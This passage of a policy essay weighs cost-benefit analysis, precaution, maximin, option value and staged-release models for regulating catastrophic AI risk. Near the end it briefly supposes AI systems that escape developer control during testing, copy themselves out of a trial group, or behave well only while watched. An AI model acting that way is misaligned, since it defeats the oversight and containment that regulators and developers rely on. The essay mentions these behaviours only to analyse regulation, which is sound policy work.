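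The package is also mostly about disease, with about $300 billion for biodefence and the detection network and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley note that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only helped against pandemics like Covid-19, for which there is a historical record. An agency therefore can't conclude that the AI part passes a cost-benefit test because the whole package does. On the same assumptions about lives and discounting, the AI part would break even if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000, but the agency would still need a reason to expect even that small a reduction.

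### The break-even figure for extinction

For a rule against extinction, the break-even method needs only a cost and the number of people at risk. If an agency counts only Americans, the loss is:

**340 million lives × $10 million = $3.4 quadrillion**

A rule costing $1 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of extinction by about 3 in 10 million, which is $1 billion divided by $3.4 quadrillion ($3,400 trillion). The last column of the table is based on an assumed risk of 0.1 percent a year without the rule, or roughly 1 percent over a decade.

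| Yearly cost of the rule | Required cut in yearly probability | Share of a 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | 3 in 100 million | 0.003% |
| $1bn | 3 in 10 million | 0.03% |
| $10bn | 3 in 1 million | 0.3% |
| $290bn (1% of GDP) | 85 in 1 million | 8.5% |
| $3,400bn | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

There is a good case for taking the $1 billion row at face value. The rule would cost each American about $3 and lower their yearly risk of death by 3 in 10 million, which is worth about $3 at the usual rate. This comparison does not require anyone to decide what humanity is worth. Agencies make the same trade when they regulate cars, so an agency that accepts it for crashes needs a reason to refuse it for AI.

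No test, survey or record of incidents could detect a change of 3 in 10 million in the risk of extinction, so the supporters of any $1 billion rule can claim that it achieves that much, and nobody can show that they are wrong. Two opposite rules could therefore both pass a cost-benefit test. For example, one rule might make developers publish their safety research so that others can use it, and another might make them keep it secret so that it doesn't speed up competitors.

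A rule may also increase the danger. Suppose an agency thinks a rule has a 51 percent chance of lowering the yearly probability by one in a million and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 2 in 100 million, worth $68 million a year, and a $1 billion rule would fail the cost-benefit test. An agency that wants to use the break-even figure should therefore spend most of its effort showing that the rule reduces the danger.

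Putting a price on extinction doesn't help an agency choose between two rules that cost the same. The better rule is the one that lowers the probability of extinction more, whether extinction is priced at $3 quadrillion or a tenth of that, so the agency would still need to estimate each rule's effect on that probability.

The test does distinguish cheap rules from very expensive ones. A programme costing 1 percent of GDP a year must remove about a twelfth of the assumed risk to pass, and reasonable people could doubt that a given programme would. For rules costing a billion dollars or less, the calculation strongly supports doing something but is little help in choosing which rule to adopt.

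### Does the value of a life stretch that far?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from how people trade money against small risks of death, and the value cannot stay the same at every level of risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 50 percent chance of death would be worth $5 million, more than most people have.

Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One* that in consistent models of people's preferences, the value of a statistical life is constant for risks below roughly 1 in 1,000. Jones's $100,000 figure is for a 1 percent risk, which is above that range, so it is less reliable than the wage studies it is based on. The risk reduction that a $1 billion rule must achieve, 3 in 10 million, is well within the range.

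Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, had the opposite worry, that the usual value of a life is too high for very small risks. In the 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which Parson was reviewing, Posner cut that value about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such risks. Parson found Posner's reasons unconvincing and pointed out that people often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar or dreadful.

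Strangely, the cut also makes Posner's price for the death of a quarter of humanity five times his price for the death of everyone. He priced an asteroid strike that kills everyone at $600 trillion, using $50,000 per life and counting each death twice to allow for future people. A smaller strike that kills 1.5 billion people is likely enough that the cut doesn't apply, so he priced it at $2 million per life, or $3 quadrillion.

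### The collider that might have destroyed the Earth

Posner applied the method to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashes gold nuclei together. Before it began operating in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a speck of unusual matter that would convert everything it touched into more of the same, shrinking the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across. Most experts thought this practically impossible.

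Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year for ten years, which left a net benefit of $400 million after costs. He then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year that the collider would cause a $600 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's life after discounting at 3 percent. Including this loss turns the net benefit into a net cost of $100 million.

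Parson showed how easily the answer changes with the inputs. If the benefits are $200 million a year, the collider is not worth building even if it is perfectly safe. If the probability of disaster is 1 in 500 million, the limit set by a team at the European laboratory CERN, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider passes the test. With a more conventional value of life, Posner's expected loss is 40 to 100 times larger, at $20 billion to $50 billion, and the collider fails badly. Parson thought the exercise useful for making people ask what the collider was for and who bore the risk, but doubted that it would help anyone decide, because people would be more likely to pick numbers to suit a decision they had already made.

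Posner also compared the loss from each danger with what society spends on avoiding it, to see whether it spends enough. Parson objected that this comparison leaves out whether more spending would reduce the danger. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the harm would be. Jones's model gives zero as the right amount in some cases for the same reason.

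The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the collider's defenders for not doing this kind of calculation. They had argued that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or turning stars into strange matter. The CERN team concluded from this that the chance of disaster over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, which it called a "safe and stringent" limit. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 bystanders. The most cautious of the limits calculated for Brookhaven corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths.

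Kent also compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk to the few people most exposed below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone would require a yearly probability below about one in a million billion.

Kent stressed that these are upper limits, not estimates. The evidence was consistent with a probability of zero, and standard physics implied that it was zero. The 120 deaths are the most that the astronomical evidence left possible, and Posner's $500 million should also be read as an upper limit.

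Nobody can derive even a limit of this kind for advanced AI, because there is no record of billions of years of comparable natural events. The available figures are experts' estimates, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Kent's main recommendation would still suit AI. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. A regulator could likewise decide how much to value a life, whose lives to count, and which discount rate to use before seeing the first draft of a rule. Parson's worry about numbers chosen to fit a decision would then be less of a concern.

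### Unlimited losses and tiny probabilities

All these calculations put a ceiling on the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that, without one, the expected loss can be infinite. This can happen when the distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. Suppose that disasters ten times as large are only five times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the step before, and the total grows without limit. If they were instead twenty times as rare, each step would add half as much as the one before, and the total would stay finite.

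Weitzman was writing about climate change. Phillips-Robins explains that the same evidence about how sensitive the climate is can mean almost no chance of warming above six degrees, or more than a 1 percent chance of warming above ten, depending on the shape of the probability distribution's tail. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are, and in standard models its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the tail is fat enough, the expected loss is then infinite, and society should give up nearly all its income to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

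The economist William Nordhaus replied that people don't behave this way. According to Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk of total destruction*, Nordhaus calculated that the theorem would have the world pay $10 trillion to avoid a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. Humanity spends perhaps $4 million a year on the danger from asteroids. This shows that the theorem doesn't describe people's preferences, but $4 million may still be too little. Posner thought it was, and Parson found that conclusion persuasive despite rejecting much else in Posner's book.

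Capping the loss removes the infinity. Phillips-Robins argues that nothing can be worse than extinction for this purpose, and that extinction is not infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death to get other things. If each living person's life is valued at $10 million, extinction costs about $82 quadrillion, and avoiding a 1 in 100 billion chance of it is worth about $820,000, far less than $10 trillion.

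The answer then depends on the analyst's ceiling. The Apollo review's figure for extinction was $550 trillion, about 150 times less than $82 quadrillion. To break even, a rule costing $1 billion a year would have to cut the yearly probability of extinction by about 2 in a million at the lower figure, or about 1 in 100 million at the higher one. The choice matters little for cheap rules, because no one can measure either reduction.

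Even with a ceiling, tiny probabilities can justify very large spending. If preventing extinction is worth $3.4 quadrillion, a one in a million chance of preventing it is worth $3.4 billion. A programme that would almost certainly save 300 people from air pollution is worth $3 billion, so it would rank below a speculative project whose backers claimed that chance. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", because anyone who describes a large enough disaster can demand money to prevent it.

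Phillips-Robins shows that ignoring small probabilities is not a good solution. Nearly everyone would accept a slightly lower chance of success to save many more lives, but repeating that trade enough times makes the chance tiny, even though each step looked sensible. Phillips-Robins argues instead that the more extravagant a claim is, the less believable it should be. Most policies have modest effects, so analysts should be suspicious of an estimate that one might save billions of people. This is one reason Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies add a written argument to such numbers.

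For AI, the objection applies more to individual rules than to the danger itself. Even the sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, which is not tiny by the standards of safety regulation. But the chance that a particular reporting rule would prevent such a catastrophe may well be tiny.

### What people would lose without AI

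A rule that slows AI down also delays any benefits AI would bring. Kent acknowledged a similar point about the collider, which had a small chance of leading to a discovery that saved many lives.

In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. Extra consumption alone is a weak reason to risk death, since each additional dollar improves a person's life less as they get richer. But Jones found that if AI also reduces mortality, relatively large risks can be worth taking. Suppose a person has 40 years left and AI would add another 40. If only years of life matter, they should accept any risk of immediate death below 50 percent, because a 50 percent chance of 80 years is as good as a certain 40.

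The 2025 model leaves these gains out of the decision because it assumes that developers will build AI anyway and calculates only how much to spend on making it safer. That is reasonable when evaluating a programme of safety research, but it would be a serious omission when evaluating a moratorium.

Suppose a rule delays by one year medical advances that would save 100,000 American lives a year. The delay costs $1 trillion, so the rule must lower the total probability of extinction by 0.03 percentage points to break even. That is 1,000 times the reduction needed to justify a $1 billion cost, so an agency could no longer assume that almost any reduction in risk would justify the rule.

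The 100,000 lives are as hypothetical as the extinction, so an analyst who demands proof of one should demand proof of the other. A year's delay would also lose only one year of benefits, while extinction would end them all. The gain in the example with 40 extra years depends on having to choose between that risk and no AI at all. If waiting a few years would make AI much safer, most people could have the longer life without taking the larger risk.

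### People not yet born

Discounting matters less if the danger is close. Over ten years, a 7 percent rate cuts a benefit roughly in half, and Shulman and Thornley's package still passes a cost-benefit test. They calculate that about 80 percent of the years of life Americans would gain from preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025.

It matters enormously for later generations. The table shows what a $10 million benefit in 200 years is worth today.

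| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 7% | $13 |
| 3% | $27,000 |
| 2% | $190,000 |
| 0% | $10 million |

At a 7 percent discount rate, an agency would not pay $20 now to save a life in 200 years. Agencies discount future benefits because money invested today grows, so a smaller sum now can pay for a larger benefit later. Over two centuries, this reasoning assumes that someone keeps the money invested and spends it on the people concerned. It also assumes that money can make up for the loss, which it cannot do for people who will never exist.

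In 2023, while the White House was revising Circular A-4, LawAI, a legal research institute, proposed that agencies count even very unlikely catastrophic risks, look ahead for a minimum number of years, and include future generations when they report who gains and who loses from a rule. It also supported discount rates that decline over time, and suggested a rate of zero for some irreversible harms. It reasoned that a resource destroyed for good cannot be invested to produce more resources later.

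The 2003 text, which is in force again, lets agencies add a calculation with a lower but positive discount rate for effects on future generations.

LawAI's argument for a zero discount rate is incomplete because the money spent on a rule could still earn a return elsewhere, even if the thing the rule protects could not. A zero rate also brings back Weitzman's problem. If each future year of human life is worth the same amount, all future years together are worth about 33 times that amount at a 3 percent rate and 100 times at 1 percent. At a zero rate, the total has no limit unless humanity eventually dies out.

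British practice has a way to avoid this problem. LawAI points out that the Treasury's discount rate includes an allowance for the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the returns from every policy. This gives the distant future less weight because it may not arrive, without treating the people in it as less important. But a rule against extinction is meant to change that chance, so an agency could not use the same rate to value outcomes with and without the rule.

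The value of preventing an extinction-level catastrophe depends greatly on how long humanity would survive afterwards, and is highest if the later danger is low. Kent supposed that 10 billion people might live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, with lifespans of 100 years. Extinction would then prevent 10¹⁷ lives, about 10 million times as many as it would end today. But if humanity faced a 17 percent chance of extinction in every century, it could expect to survive for only about five more centuries.

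Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on such numbers. If the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley would instead count future people only to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay to protect them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

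This approach lets surveys measure how much weight future generations should get, but it leaves that decision to people alive today. It would change few decisions about inexpensive AI rules, which already need only a tiny effect to break even when an agency counts only Americans alive today. Counting future generations matters more for a costly measure such as a long moratorium, because their interests could outweigh the benefits that people alive now would lose.

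## Arguments for and against acting without a probability

Every calculation so far has needed a probability of disaster or a belief about how much a rule would lower it. Some lawyers and philosophers argue that a government may act against a possible catastrophe without either. They usually start from Knightian uncertainty, in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. Keynes later gave as examples the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. Sunstein (2024) suggests in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that AI may be another example. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10 percent or 60 percent.

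### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive. It emerged in West Germany in the 1970s in response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea, and now has more than twenty definitions. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, sorts the main ones by strictness.

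| Version | Example | When it applies | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Governments should not use scientific doubt as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" |
| Strong | Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Precautions, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
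| Super-strong | A definition from 2002 | A risk of significant damage whose nature or likelihood is uncertain | No activity until evidence shows that the damage will not occur |

The weak version only takes away an excuse for inaction, and few people object to it. The words "cost-effective" still leave an agency with most of its usual work. Kaivanto takes them to mean measures whose benefits exceed their costs, in which case the agency still needs a cost-benefit analysis. They can also mean the cheapest way of reaching a goal already chosen. Suppose two rules would each halve the chance of losing control of an AI system, one for $1 billion a year and the other for $3 billion. The cheaper rule is more cost-effective, but that doesn't show that halving the chance is worth $1 billion a year.

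The strong version of the precautionary principle does not mention costs, and it reverses the burden of proof. The reversal matters most when nobody can prove that an AI system is either dangerous or safe. With the same evidence, the developer may release the system if the government must prove it dangerous, but not if the developer must prove it safe. The super-strong version demands more certainty than a criminal court does, and no AI developer could meet that standard.

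In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more burning of coal. Even a rule without such side effects costs money, which makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Estimates at the time ranged from one death for every $7 million of regulatory costs to one for every $50 million. Sunstein gives the example of a proposed limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. At $7 million per death, the cost would have led to almost 30 deaths, so the principle would forbid the limit as well as require it.

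The same is true of AI, which might cure major diseases or destroy humanity. As Phillips-Robins points out, a government cannot use the principle to determine whether building such systems is riskier than refraining.

This objection defeats a principle that treats all risks alike. It is weaker against a principle limited to catastrophes, because the possible disaster on one side may be far larger than any harm on the other. Sunstein himself would accept a principle that gives careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weighs the risks on each side, but an agency that weighs those risks is already doing part of a cost-benefit analysis.

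### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring all other outcomes. The figures below are invented.

| | The AI system stays under control | People lose control of it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow its release | Gain of $100bn | Loss of $10,000bn |
| Restrict its release | Gain of $60bn | Loss of $200bn |

An agency using maximin would restrict the release, because a worst-case loss of $200 billion is better than one of $10,000 billion. The $40 billion that the restriction costs if the system is safe does not affect the decision. The agency would restrict the release even if the chance of losing control were one in a trillion, whereas an agency that maximised expected net benefit would do so only if the chance were above about 0.4 percent.

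The restriction in the table makes the worst case milder, but many proposed AI rules would only make it less likely. Suppose a testing rule costs $40 billion and halves the chance of losing control, without limiting the damage if control is lost. The worst case is a loss of $10,000 billion without the rule and $10,040 billion with it, so the rule fails under maximin. Phillips-Robins describes a similar problem with pandemics, where no policy rules out the worst case and maximin therefore offers no guidance on which policy to choose. Strictly applied, maximin thus gives little support to advocates of tests, audits and reporting rules for AI.

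In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but finds it attractive under four conditions. Two are that the worst case is fairly likely, or that it is very unlikely but bad enough to justify action anyway. In both, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might reach the same result. The other two are a fat-tailed distribution and Knightian uncertainty. Under either of these, Sunstein hesitates if removing the danger would be very expensive or would give up a chance of enormous gains, which he calls "miracles".

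Sunstein examines Knightian uncertainty in more detail in his 2024 paper. He starts with the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin was plausible when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle and added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein doubts that people care so little about the gains in most real disputes. Eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

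Sunstein therefore proposes asking how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much a government gives up by avoiding the worse one. Suppose a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Under maximin, the government would ban it. Sunstein would probably allow it, because a loss of $10 million is tolerable. If the worst case were extinction, the argument for a ban would be much stronger. This comparison doesn't require probabilities, but someone must be able to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

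Sunstein also warns about using maximin when there are many dangers. A society that spent whatever it took to remove one catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90 percent chance of happening. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples and leaves the choice of measures to judgement.

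### Does every choice imply a probability?

Phillips-Robins thinks this approach rests on a mistake. On this view, an official who decides not to regulate AI is relying on a probability, even if it is unstated, because the decision makes sense only if the official believes the danger is small enough. Similarly, people may say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work, which suggests they think the chance is low.

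Some decision theorists support this view with a Dutch book argument. Suppose an official would sell one ticket for $10 that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2040, and another for $80 that pays $100 if it does not. Anyone could buy both for $90 and be certain of collecting $100. To avoid such losses, the official must set prices that follow the rules of probability. The official could refuse to sell tickets, but Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers cannot avoid choosing a policy.

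Critics answer that a number obtained in this way may be worthless. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that a political scientist could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but that nobody would think of acting on it. Sunstein adds that an observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, even though the dogs can still face real uncertainty. Phillips-Robins accepts that such estimates are often poor but concludes that officials should improve them, because the intuitions behind a precautionary rule suffer from the same biases.

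A better reply is that a choice shows only whether the official's estimate is above or below a threshold. Suppose a rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by 0.001 percentage points. An official who adopts it on cost-benefit grounds must believe that it lowers the probability by at least that much, and one who rejects it on those grounds must believe that it lowers it by less. The official also needs some belief before choosing, so a figure that an observer infers from the choice afterwards doesn't help.

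The Dutch book argument does not require an exact figure either. An official might pay at most $5 for the catastrophe ticket and refuse to sell it for less than $40. If the official's prices for the opposite ticket are consistent with these, no set of trades can guarantee the official a loss. It is therefore coherent to believe only that the probability lies between 5 and 40 percent. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of probability along these lines in 1991.

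A range of estimates is often enough to decide whether to adopt a rule. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting even if nobody can say which figure is most likely. He calls this "bounded" uncertainty and thinks the unbounded kind is rare in regulation.

When they have no probability, some people treat all the possible outcomes as equally likely, but the resulting probabilities depend on how they list the outcomes. If they list only safety and disaster, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, but if they divide disaster into misuse, accident and loss of control, it rises to 75 percent.

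Phillips-Robins rightly argues that an agency should state its numbers, because readers can then challenge them. But as critics point out, an agency that gives a single number can claim more knowledge than anyone has. Publishing a written argument alongside the numbers, as Phillips-Robins proposes, partly answers this criticism. Having to give reasons should make officials think harder and consult more outside experts, and should let Congress and the public respond. The written argument matters most when the rule would pass a cost-benefit test at one end of the range of estimates and fail at the other, because the agency must then explain which end it is relying on and why.

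### The case for precaution on AI

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that maximin is well suited to AI because the technology's progress has been hard to predict and hundreds of experts have warned of catastrophe. They want governments to regulate the technology itself, starting with research and development, as well as its particular uses, but they do not propose a ban.

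They offer four replies to the objection that precaution would forfeit AI's benefits. One is that many benefits come with harms, such as growth that puts people out of work, and that regulation can leave most uses of AI alone. This is a good defence of moderate rules, but such rules may not need maximin to justify them.

Their second reply is that avoiding extinction can be worth giving up even enormous gains, because human life is already valuable and people will keep innovating without extremely capable AI. This argument is strong if the rule would prevent extinction, but much weaker if the rule has only a small and unknown chance of doing so, because the gains would then nearly always be lost without preventing extinction.

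They also suggest that a government could relax its rules if it needed advanced AI against an asteroid or a deadly pandemic. In a footnote, they acknowledge that it might then be too late to develop the AI, but do not think this justifies avoiding all regulation. Finally, they argue that there is a moral duty to take the safer route, particularly because later generations can still choose to speed up but nobody can reverse an extinction.

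Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They reason that precaution has become a general principle of international law and that the human right to life requires states to protect people from threats. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. Human-rights courts could give such a duty some force, because they already hear complaints about threats to life.

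The strictest part of the precautionary argument for regulating AI has the least legal support. It would require developers to show that they fully understand a product's dangers before selling it, but its proponents acknowledge that reversing the burden of proof has not yet won enough international acceptance. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse it in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. Scholars also disagree about whether the precautionary principle applies outside environmental law.

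Druzin and colleagues insist that "cost-effective" does not mean "justified by cost-benefit analysis", and they cite Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* in support. In it, Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can assign. His later papers support them less, because there he considers what a government would lose by avoiding the worst case. A court that accepted the general duty to act would still have to decide how much a state must spend.

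### The case against

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while experts do not agree that it poses an existential risk. He thinks governments should postpone any regulation of that risk until they know more. However, only the benefits that a particular rule would take away matter for this argument. Even if AI brings great benefits, it is far from certain that requiring safety tests would reduce them much. Arbel and colleagues also argue that AI's future benefits are as uncertain as its risks.

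Bronwyn Howell argues in AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that present AI rules do not suit generative models such as ChatGPT. The rules grew out of precautionary methods for managing the risks of older "big data" systems. Howell prefers rules for specific applications to general rules for the technology.

This approach works best when the harm depends on how someone uses a model. A hospital regulator can set rules for diagnosis, and a bank regulator can set rules for lending. But a model that escapes its developer's control during testing has not yet been put to use, so rules like these would not cover it. Howell's argument is therefore stronger for everyday harms than for loss of control.

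Some industry groups want governments to follow an "innovation principle" instead. Under its mild form, officials should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Under its strong form, innovation goes ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, which puts the burden of proof back on the government. Kaivanto argues that the mild form is compatible with weak precaution, because under both the government should consider the consequences of its mistakes. The strong forms of the two principles conflict because each treats one value as too important to trade against anything else.

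In Kaivanto's model, a government can err by blocking a safe technology or by allowing a dangerous one. It compares the expected cost of each mistake. If one cost is far larger, the government should act at once to avoid that mistake. If the costs are closer, it should wait and monitor, perhaps with a trial supervised by a regulator.

If the science cannot distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones at all, the decision depends only on which mistake has the higher expected cost. Suppose that blocking a safe AI system would cost $50 billion and allowing a dangerous one would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of danger is 1 percent, the expected cost is about $50 billion for blocking the system and $100 billion for allowing it, so the government should block it. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected cost of allowing it falls to $10 billion, and the government should allow it. Kaivanto's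 model therefore clarifies the disagreement but still requires a probability.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Both sides recommend waiting, but McGinnis wants governments to wait before regulating, while Arbel and colleagues want a slower approach to the technology. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision when better data may arrive, but warns that delay also has costs. The wiser choice depends largely on whether regulation or the technology's advance would be harder to undo.

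In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a choice has extra value, which economists call option value, if it keeps other choices open. For example, suppose a company plans to publish a model that anyone can download. Once it is published, nobody can withdraw it. If the model is safe, publishing it is worth $80 billion now or $75 billion a year later. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it does $500 billion of damage. The table shows the expected net benefit of each choice.

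| Assumption | Publish now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can withdraw the model, and a year's research reveals whether it is safe | $22bn | $67.5bn |
| Nobody can withdraw the model, and the research reveals nothing | $22bn | $17.5bn |
| The company can withdraw the model after $5bn of damage, and the research reveals whether it is safe | $71.5bn | $67.5bn |

Publishing now has a positive net benefit in every row, so it would pass a test in which the only alternative was never publishing. In the top row, waiting is worth three times as much as publishing now, because the company then publishes only if the model turns out to be safe. Waiting loses its advantage if the research reveals nothing or if the company can withdraw the model cheaply.

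Option value also reduces the need for an exact probability. Under the assumptions in the top row, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 percent, so people who put that chance at 2 percent and people who put it at 40 percent should both wait.

Option value can also be a reason not to restrict AI, because delay can cause losses that are hard or impossible to reverse. People may die during the delay because they lack a drug that AI would have helped to find. A rule may be hard to repeal once officials and companies have adapted to it, and a country that pauses may not catch up with its rivals. Option value supports restricting AI only if these losses are smaller or easier to reverse than the harm from release. It more clearly supports cheap preparations, such as training officials and testing shutdown procedures, because these leave a government free to decide later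 whether to act.

### Models of gradual release

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use a mathematical model to study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and their damage continues indefinitely. A sector should switch once:

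**this year's gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if it cannot**

The paper's example assumes a 20 percent chance that the technology will lead to disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives after twenty years on average, so the overall chance of disaster starts at about 1 percent a year. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers society's estimate that the technology is dangerous, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after twenty years and 3 percent after forty.

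In the model, the best policy is therefore to start slowly, with the sectors where the new technology could do the least harm. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

The long delays depend heavily on the assumption that damage grows with the technology and never ends. At the model's discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of that damage is about 71 times the first year's damage if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it improves by 3.8 percent. If a sector's damage would be smaller than its output, faster improvement speeds up adoption in that sector.

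Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people are neutral towards risk and learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they adopt the technology. If people learned mainly by using it, they would learn less by holding back. Joshua Gans showed in a 2024 paper that learning through use can justify faster adoption when adoption is reversible, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026).

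The model suits harms that stay within the sectors using AI. But a single system in one sector might be enough to cause a loss-of-control disaster, and keeping AI out of the other sectors would do little to limit it.

Guerreiro and colleagues study a single AI product over two periods. The developer is more optimistic about the danger than the rest of society and bears little of the harm. A tax on the harm fails because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. A tax adjusted for the developer's beliefs would work, but the regulator cannot observe those beliefs, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

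The best policy in their model has two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the product to a trial group and uses the results to decide whether to approve the product for everyone or withdraw it.

The best size for the trial depends on how much people would learn from it and how much harm it would do. Suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the share of the population in the trial, reaching certainty only if everyone takes part. If the information would be worth, per person in the population, a fifth of the trial's net harm to society per user, the best trial covers 1 percent of the population and has a 10 percent chance of producing the information. If the information would be worth two-fifths of that harm, the best trial covers 4 percent and has a 20 percent chance.

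Guerreiro and colleagues note that when they first presented their paper, people found deliberate limits on release implausible. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about the risks before a wider release. Anthropic chose to do this without a regulator. The paper's model predicts that developers will sometimes run such trials but make them larger than is best for society.

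The result depends on the regulator being able to reverse the release. If it cannot, the paper's best policy is to skip the trial, allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms, and forbid the rest. That seems too simple, because it leaves out any later decision in which the regulator could use the trial's results. If the harm stayed within the trial group, the regulator could still learn from it and protect everyone else.

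The paper also assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users. That may be roughly right for fraud or misinformation, but it is a poor assumption for an AI system that could copy itself out of the trial or that behaves well only while people are watching. The case for gradual release is therefore stronger for misuse and ordinary accidents than for loss of control. Both models also require the regulator to start with an estimate of expected harm, so neither shows how to act without a probability.

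### Does demanding evidence favour harms that have already happened?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that governments will systematically neglect certain risks if they require too much evidence before regulating AI. Evidence is easier to gather about harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence, which helped them delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors proposed that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as those on registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

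Rishi Bommasani and colleagues were more favourable to the idea in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025). They wanted scientific understanding to guide AI policy, and policy to speed up the production of evidence. The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. The main difference is that Casper and his co-authors worry more about what happens while the evidence is missing.

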